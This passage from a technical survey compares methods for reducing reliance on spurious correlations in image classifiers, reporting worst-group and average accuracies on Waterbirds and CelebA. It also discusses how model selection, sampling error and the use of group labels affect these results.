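Using the whole loss history removes the need to stop the reference model at the right moment. A waterbird on water and a waterbird on land may both have almost no loss at the end of training, but the loss on the first will have dropped much sooner. Repeating images raised the minority share of the training data from 5% to 66% on Waterbirds, but raised the share of blond men on CelebA only from 0.8% to 9.4%.

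TAB reached a WGA of 55.9% on Waterbirds and 40.0% on CelebA, compared with 44.9% and 34.8% for ERM. Group DRO, which uses group labels for the training images, reached 68.5% and 85.7%. These figures come from a small network and, for CelebA, from 15% of the usual training images, so they are not comparable with standard benchmark results.

TAB's price of unawareness is exactly 1, but any method with a single candidate would have that score, however poor the candidate. On CelebA, the average LfF candidate did better than TAB, at 45.6%. TAB also takes its step size and weight penalty from ERM, and it stops the final network by average validation accuracy. It therefore has no settings specific to correcting the bias, but it keeps the general ones, which also affect WGA. Its clearest advantage is speed. On coloured digits, the full search for JTT took 14.8 times as long as a run of TAB.

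### When the validation set has almost no minority images

Even true group labels are of little use if there are too few. Liu and colleagues tested this by tuning JTT on smaller parts of the validation sets. With a tenth of the Waterbirds set, or about 13 waterbirds on land, WGA was 86.9%, as good as with the full set. With a twentieth, or about seven, WGA fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, a twentieth of the set should contain about nine blond men, and WGA was still 82.2%. Tuning JTT thus needed few labelled minority images, although the search covered only a few settings.

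Delzer and Bender (April 2026) compared five correction methods under much harder conditions in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, using small, heavily skewed datasets. Each dataset had 800 training and 200 validation images, except for one set of microscope images, which they used unchanged. Every minority group had eight training images and two validation images.

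With two images from a group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier whose true accuracy on the group is 40% will get both right 16% of the time, while one with a true accuracy of 80% will miss at least one 36% of the time. A search over many settings is therefore likely to turn up some poor classifiers with perfect scores. The tolerance formula of Garg and colleagues would give 42 points for two images at 90% accuracy, though the approximation behind it is unreliable with so few images.

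Delzer and Bender selected models by the average of the four group accuracies rather than by the worst one. This does little to reduce the noise from small groups. Misclassifying one image in a group of two lowers the average by 12.5 points, while misclassifying one in a group of 98 lowers it by about a quarter of a point.

Model selection was unreliable even with the true group labels. One of the methods tested, P-ClArC, estimates the direction in feature space that corresponds to the spurious attribute and removes it at a chosen layer of the network. In one version of the hair-colour task on CelebA, removing it at the first layer worked best on the validation images, but the sixth layer was best on the test images. On a simple artificial dataset, where the class depended on the brightness of a small square and the spurious attribute was the brightness of the background, the same layer was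 best on both sets. Two images can represent dark backgrounds fairly well, but they can't cover all the ways men's faces differ.

Inferred group labels made choosing a model even harder. Delzer and Bender inferred the groups by clustering heatmaps of the network's decisions. For hair colour, they got no usable groups because the clusters followed background colour instead of gender. In a smile-recognition task where a watermark was the spurious attribute, only 20% of the images assigned to one minority group belonged there.

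In that task they also tested RR-ClArC, which penalizes the network for responding to the spurious direction. The selected model had an average group accuracy of 57.0% with inferred labels and 68.7% with true ones. Training with inferred labels also produced a model that came close to 68.7%, but it was not selected because it ranked twelfth on the inferred validation groups.

The most consistent method in the study, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, selects models without group labels. It alters images until the network changes its prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the class has changed. If the network switches from "not smiling" to "smiling" because the watermark became darker, the teacher will disagree. The selection score, *feedback accuracy*, is the share of altered images on which the teacher agrees with the network's new prediction. This method had the highest average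 group accuracy in six of nine test cases. However, the teacher was a network that Delzer and Bender had trained on data with groups of equal size. A user would instead need a person to judge the altered images, and that person would have to know what defines the class, though not which attribute is spurious.

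## How the accuracies compare on Waterbirds and CelebA

The table below gives one result, in percent, for each of the main methods. The year refers to the method, and the last column names the researchers who report the figures, often in a later paper that copied them. The report by Arefin and colleagues is from 2024, and all the others are from 2026. A dash marks a missing average.

| Label access | Method | Waterbirds, WGA | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, WGA | CelebA, average | Source |
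|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | ERM | 63.3 | 97.3 | 40.3 | 95.7 | Garg and colleagues |
| Nowhere | GEORGE (2020) | 76.2 | 95.7 | 53.7 | 94.6 | Garg and colleagues |
| Nowhere | MaskTune (2022) | 86.4 | 93.0 | 78.0 | 91.3 | Luo and colleagues |
| Nowhere | XRM with Group DRO (2023) | 88.1 | – | 89.1 | – | Wang and colleagues |
| Nowhere | ExMap (2024) | 92.5 | 96.0 | 84.4 | 91.8 | Garg and colleagues |
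| Nowhere | CoBalT (2024) | 89.0 | – | 89.2 | – | Arefin and colleagues |
| Nowhere | SAGE (2026) | 89.5 | 93.5 | 85.7 | 90.1 | Luo and colleagues |
| Nowhere | Neural classification tree (2026) | 88.0 | 92.8 | 86.1 | 88.4 | Garg and colleagues |
| Validation, selection only | Just Train Twice (2021) | 86.7 | 93.3 | 81.1 | 88.0 | Garg and colleagues |
| Validation, selection only | Correct-n-Contrast (2022) | 88.5 | 90.9 | 88.8 | 89.9 | Garg and colleagues |
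| Validation, selection only | AFR (2023) | 90.4 | 94.2 | 82.0 | 91.3 | Jo and colleagues |
| Validation, fitting | Deep feature reweighting (2022) | 92.9 | 93.3 | 88.3 | 91.3 | Luo and colleagues |
| Validation, fitting | ProME (2026) | 93.1 | – | 89.3 | – | Wang and colleagues |
| Validation, fitting | Optimal transport reweighting (2026) | 90.9 | 92.7 | 90.4 | 91.2 | Jo and colleagues |
| Training | Group DRO (2019) | 90.7 | 92.7 | 89.3 | 92.8 | Garg and colleagues |

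ExMap and XRM are classed here as methods without group labels, following Garg and colleagues and Wang and colleagues. On Waterbirds, however, ExMap benefits from refitting its last layer on validation images whose backgrounds are balanced. SAGE does not use the benchmark's validation images, so its accuracy of 89.5% does not depend on that balance.

The table leaves out self-supervised encoders because most of its rows start from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with class labels. An ordinary last layer on the largest DINOv2 encoder reaches 92.8% on Waterbirds, which would rank near the top of the table.

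### The same method in different papers

Few of these rows come from a common experiment. Wang and colleagues warn that their own comparison is of published results rather than controlled runs. The WGA of a single method can therefore differ a great deal from paper to paper:

| Reported by | ERM, Waterbirds | ERM, CelebA | Just Train Twice, Waterbirds | Just Train Twice, CelebA | Group DRO, Waterbirds | Group DRO, CelebA |
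|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues | 62.6% | 47.7% | 83.8% | 81.5% | 90.6% | 89.3% |
| Garg and colleagues | 63.3% | 40.3% | 86.7% | 81.1% | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Luo and colleagues | 73.2% | 44.6% | 86.7% | 81.1% | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 74.9% | 46.9% | 86.7% | 81.1% | 91.4% | 88.9% |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 79.7% | 85.6% | 75.6% | 87.1% | 86.9% |

Across papers, the reported accuracy of Group DRO varies by 4.3 points on Waterbirds and 2.4 on CelebA, while that of ERM varies by 22.9 and 39.4. A method's apparent benefit therefore depends mostly on which paper's ERM result it is compared with. In Garg and colleagues' figures, Just Train Twice beats ERM by 23.4 points on Waterbirds and 40.8 on CelebA. In Idrissi and colleagues' figures, it beats ERM by 0.1 points on Waterbirds and falls 4.1 points below it on CelebA.

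Model selection explains much of this. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings for every method, ran each combination five times, and chose the combination and stopping epoch by WGA on the validation set. Their ERM results therefore relied on group labels for the validation set. When they selected by average validation accuracy instead, ERM's WGA fell by 15.6 points, averaged over Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets.

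The disagreement over EIIL, which infers environments from a reference model, is harder to explain. Garg and colleagues list a WGA of 87.3% on Waterbirds and 81.3% on CelebA, while Wang and colleagues list 78.7% and 83.3%. Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Spread Spurious Attribute*, credit the 78.7% to the paper by Creager and colleagues that introduced EIIL, but Garg and colleagues credit the 87.3% to the same paper. A misprint in one number is unlikely because the average accuracies also differ, with 96.9% reported alongside the 78.7% and 93.1% alongside the 87.3%. Ghosal and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group*, also give 78.7%, but they copied it from Nam and colleagues, so it isn't independent confirmation.

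Other rows have smaller conflicts. Arefin and colleagues list XRM at 86.1% on Waterbirds, two points lower than in the main table, and at 89.8% on CelebA, 0.7 points higher. For deep feature reweighting on Waterbirds, Luo and colleagues give a WGA of 92.9% and an average accuracy of 93.3%, while Garg and colleagues give 92.1% and 96.7%, though both cite the original paper.

### Two kinds of average accuracy

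On Waterbirds, "average accuracy" can mean the share of test images that a classifier gets right, or the mean of the group accuracies weighted by the groups' shares of the training set. Take a classifier with these accuracies:

| Group | Accuracy | Test images | Training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 99% | 2,255 | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 80% | 2,255 | 184 |
| Waterbirds on land | 70% | 642 | 56 |
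| Waterbirds on water | 95% | 642 | 1,057 |

The model classifies 87.9% of the test images correctly, but its average accuracy is 97.1% when each group is weighted by its share of the training set. Most of the nine-point gap comes from landbirds on water, which make up 39% of the test set and 4% of the training set.

Papers often omit which average they use, but arithmetic can sometimes settle it. Garg and colleagues list ERM with a WGA of 63.3% and an average of 97.3%. The smallest groups each hold 11.1% of the test images. Even with no mistakes outside one of them, a classifier with that WGA could get at most

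$$100-0.111\times(100-63.3)=95.9\%$$

of the test images right. The 97.3% must therefore use training weights.

Luo and colleagues list ERM with a worst-group accuracy of 73.2% and an average accuracy of 90.8%. ERM typically classifies 99% of landbirds on land correctly. If their network did too, its average weighted by each group's share of the training set would be at least 92.0%, since no other group can be below 73.2%. So the 90.8% is probably the unweighted share of test images classified correctly.

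How an average is weighted can change whether a method appears to beat ERM. SAGE has an average of 93.5% on Waterbirds, which is 2.7 points above ERM in the comparison of Luo and colleagues but 3.8 points below the 97.3% for the ERM of Garg and colleagues. Group DRO's average is also 4.6 points below that 97.3%. But the ERM network that Liu and colleagues trained, which had the same weighted average of 97.3%, classified only about 86% of the balanced test images correctly, and Group DRO would be more accurate over those images.

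The choice of group weights for average accuracy matters less when a classifier's group accuracies are close together, because any weights then give nearly the same mean. It also matters little on CelebA, where the test set has almost the same group proportions as the training set, so comparisons of average accuracy are safer there.

### Sampling error in the worst group

WGA depends on a small part of the test set. If a classifier's true accuracy on a group is p and the test set has n images from that group, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

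$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An accuracy of 90% on 642 waterbirds on land has a standard error of 1.2 points. The CelebA test set has only 180 images of blond men, according to Luo and colleagues, so misclassifying one more image lowers the group's accuracy by 0.56 points. At an accuracy of 88%, the standard error for this group is 2.4 points, and the 95% interval extends nearly five points in each direction.

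The variation that papers report with a result does not include this sampling error. It usually comes from repeating the training with different random seeds, and every run is tested on the same 180 blond men. SAGE's WGA on CelebA varies by only 0.3 points between runs, about half the effect of misclassifying one man, but another sample of 180 blond men could easily move it by two points.

Two methods tested on the same images share part of this error, since a hard photo is hard for both. Only the images on which they disagree affect the difference between them. If two classifiers with similar accuracy disagree on a fraction d of the group's n images, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/n). If they disagree on 10% of the blond men, or 18 people, the standard error is still 2.4 points. Group DRO's lead over Correct-n-Contrast on CelebA, 89.3% against 88.8%, corresponds to one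 more man classified correctly.

Taking the lowest of several measurements also lowers measured WGA. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90% on both groups of waterbirds, the lower of its two measured accuracies will be about 89.3% on average, because each has random error. This effect is larger for a classifier with equal accuracies across groups than for one with a single weak group.

The worst group may not be the smallest. Once a method has improved accuracy on blond men, non-blond women may become the worst group. The CelebA test set has 9,767 of them, so the sampling error in worst-group accuracy then falls to a few tenths of a point. Readers can tell which group is worst only if a paper reports all the group accuracies.

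### Simple balancing baselines

Idrissi and colleagues tested how much of the gain depends on a special method by comparing Just Train Twice and Group DRO with four ways of balancing the data: subsampling or reweighting, applied to either classes or groups. *Subsampling* discards random images until all classes or groups are as small as the smallest. *Reweighting* keeps every image but draws those from smaller classes or groups more often. Balancing classes requires only class labels, while balancing groups requires group labels for the training images. All methods used the same search procedure and validation group labels for selection.

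| Method | Group labels in training | Waterbirds images kept | Waterbirds, WGA | CelebA images kept | CelebA, WGA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 4,795 | 85.5% | 162,770 | 79.7% |
| Just Train Twice | No | 4,795 | 85.6% | 162,770 | 75.6% |
| Class subsampling | No | 2,226 | 82.4% | 48,534 | 79.9% |
| Class reweighting | No | 4,795 | 86.1% | 162,770 | 82.9% |
| Group subsampling | Yes | 224 | 89.1% | 5,548 | 85.6% |
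| Group reweighting | Yes | 4,795 | 87.6% | 162,770 | 84.3% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 4,795 | 87.1% | 162,770 | 86.9% |

Class reweighting did at least as well as Just Train Twice on both datasets, with four settings to tune instead of six and about half the running time. But the differences in accuracy are small. On CelebA, Just Train Twice varied by 7.7 points between runs, and Idrissi and colleagues found no statistically significant differences on the two image datasets among the methods that don't use group labels in training.

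This tests Just Train Twice more strictly than most papers do, since its competitors received equal tuning. Error-based weights may still be useful, since Liu and colleagues got 81.1% on CelebA with the same method, and a search of 50 random combinations may have missed their settings.

Group subsampling has the most surprising result in the table, reaching 89.1% on Waterbirds with 56 images from each group, less than 5% of the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues had found a WGA of only 35.6% after retraining every layer on 532 balanced images. A likely reason is that Idrissi and colleagues started from ImageNet weights, so they needed the images only to adapt an encoder that already represented birds.

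Group reweighting, which draws rare images repeatedly, needs careful early stopping because a large network can memorize the repeated images. Subsampling discards images instead and gives stable results in long training runs. Idrissi and colleagues recommend trying subsampling first because of this stability and because it is much faster.

Their results also indicate where group labels help most. Averaged over all four datasets, Group DRO had a WGA of 80.5% and class reweighting 76.2%, so using group labels in training added about four points. Removing group labels from the validation set lowered WGA by 14.9 points for Group DRO, 13.1 for class reweighting, and 10.4 for group subsampling, the smallest drop. With a limited budget, it therefore makes more sense to label validation images before training images.

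### What a few group labels buy

A small set of group-labelled images can do more than select a model. *Spread Spurious Attribute* (SSA), the method of Nam and colleagues, uses it to train a classifier for the spurious attribute, which then labels the rest of the training set:

1. Divide the group-labelled images into one part for training the attribute classifier and one for checking it. Divide the ordinary training images as well, so that the classifier labels only images on which it did not train.
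2. Train on the labelled images with their true attributes. On unlabelled images, treat the classifier's own prediction as the truth if its confidence exceeds a threshold.
3. Give each group its own threshold, as described below.
4. Label every training image with its predicted attribute, and run Group DRO on the resulting pseudo-groups.

The thresholds in step 3 prevent the large groups from taking over. The smallest group g_min has a fixed threshold. Every other group g has the lowest threshold that satisfies

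$$n_g^{\text{labelled}}+n_g^{\text{confident}}\;\le\;n_{g_{\min}}^{\text{labelled}}+n_{g_{\min}}^{\text{confident}}$$

where the counts are the labelled images of a group and the unlabelled ones confidently assigned to it. In one run on CelebA, a single threshold for all groups let in 712 images as blond men among more than 105,000, or 0.68%. With separate thresholds, the supposed blond men made up 716 of 2,426 images, or 29.5%.

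That run used 5% of the validation set, a sample with only eight blond men. The attribute classifier correctly classified the gender of 75.7% of blond men and 92.7% of blond women. At these rates, the pseudo-group for blond men would contain about 1,050 men and 1,670 women from the training set. Although most of its members would be women, its share of blond men would still be far higher than the 9.4% in the error set of Just Train Twice. Group DRO with these pseudo-groups reached a WGA of 86.7%.

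Ghosal and Li keep the attribute classifier's uncertainty instead of forcing each image into one group. In their method, PG-DRO, image i belongs to group g with a probability Q_ig, and the training loss is

$$\max_g\left\{\frac{1}{\tilde n_g}\sum_i Q_{ig}\,\ell_i+\frac{C}{\sqrt{\tilde n_g}}\right\},\qquad \tilde n_g=\sum_i Q_{ig}$$

Here ℓ_i is the loss on image i, and the term with C is the same adjustment for small groups that Sagawa and colleagues added to Group DRO. If the classifier gives a blond person a 55% probability of being a man, 0.55 of that person's loss counts towards blond men and 0.45 towards blond women. A wrong guess near 50% therefore assigns only about half the loss to the wrong group, whereas a hard label would assign all of it. If every probability is zero or one, PG-DRO is identical to Group DRO.

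The WGAs with all, a tenth and a twentieth of the validation group labels were:

| Group-labelled images | SSA | PG-DRO |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 1,199 | 89.0% | 91.0% |
| Waterbirds, about 120 | 88.9% | 90.3% |
| Waterbirds, about 60 | 87.1% | 89.2% |
| CelebA, 19,867 | 89.8% | 90.0% |
| CelebA, about 1,990 | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| CelebA, about 990 | 86.7% | 89.4% |

Ghosal and Li report that PG-DRO reached 89.4% worst-group accuracy on CelebA with group labels for 988 images. Group DRO reached 88.7% with group labels for all 182,637 training and validation images. The difference is about one correctly classified image of a blond man, so the two methods did about equally well, but PG-DRO needed only about half a percent of the labels. Its average accuracy was 92.0%, close to Group DRO's 92.8%.

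Soft groups accounted for only part of this. With the same attribute classifier and the same 5% of labels, Group DRO on hard pseudo-groups reached 87.5% on both datasets, while PG-DRO reached 89.2% on Waterbirds and 89.4% on CelebA. When the attribute classifier also learned from unlabelled images and had the full validation set, soft groups made no difference on CelebA. A reasonably accurate guess at the attribute seems to matter more than how the training loss handles uncertainty in that guess.

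Ghosal and Li also tried a zero-shot attribute classifier, which needs no labelled examples but still requires someone to know which attribute to recognize. With this classifier, PG-DRO had a worst-group accuracy (WGA) of 89.4% on Waterbirds and 88.8% on CelebA. Ghosal and Li usually select models by WGA on the validation set, which requires group labels. If they did so here, these results also relied on group labels.

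### The remaining shortfall

The five most accurate methods without group labels differ from Group DRO by these amounts, in percentage points:

| Method | Waterbirds, WGA | CelebA, WGA | CelebA, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExMap | +1.8 | −4.9 | −1.0 |
| SAGE | −1.2 | −3.6 | −2.7 |
| CoBalT | −1.7 | −0.1 | – |
| XRM with Group DRO | −2.6 | −0.2 | – |
| Neural classification tree | −2.7 | −3.2 | −4.4 |

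Each of the newer methods trails Group DRO on at least one dataset, but by less than five points. GEORGE, from 2020, trailed by 14.5 points on Waterbirds and 35.6 on CelebA. CoBalT and XRM nearly match Group DRO on CelebA, and their deficits on Waterbirds are not much larger than the sampling error. ProME does better than Group DRO on Waterbirds. It refits the last layer on group-labelled validation images and has a worst-group accuracy of 93.1%, four points above CoBalT and five above XRM.

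On CelebA, the classification tree's loss of average accuracy relative to Group DRO is better established than its loss of WGA. The tree averages 88.4% and Group DRO 92.8%, a difference of 4.4 points, or almost 880 of the 19,962 test images. This is much larger than the standard error of an average, about 0.2 points, and the 0.9 points by which the tree's average varied between runs. The WGA difference of 3.2 points amounts to six images if blond men are the worst group for both methods.

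The two losses are connected because predicting "blond" more readily corrects some mistakes among the 180 blond men but adds others among the 17,302 non-blond people. Each added percentage point of error in the non-blond group means 173 fewer correct answers. Always answering "not blond" would be right on 86.7% of the test set, only 1.7 points less than the tree, but would have a WGA of zero. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the consequences of the mistakes in use, which neither average accuracy nor WGA measures.

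A method can reach a high WGA without a large loss of average accuracy. Jo and colleagues list LEIA, a 2026 method that uses validation group labels, with a WGA of 85.0% and an average of 95.2% on CelebA, slightly above the 94.9% average they give for ERM. SAGE has almost the same WGA but an average of 90.1%. Among the methods in the main table that use no group labels and have a WGA above 80%, ExMap has the highest known average, at 91.8%.

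The methods also rank differently on the two datasets. ExMap has the highest WGA of the five on Waterbirds and the lowest on CelebA, while CoBalT is third on Waterbirds and first on CelebA. The rank correlation between the datasets is −0.6. Five methods from different papers are too few to show that doing well on one dataset predicts doing badly on the other, but these results don't support using Waterbirds alone to choose a method for another problem.

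High worst-group accuracy on either dataset is weak evidence that a method has identified the spurious attribute, because a pretrained encoder and balanced validation images also raise it substantially on Waterbirds, as does class balancing on CelebA. Comparing the method with class reweighting and an equally well-tuned ERM baseline, all with the same encoder, validation images and selection rule, would give stronger evidence.
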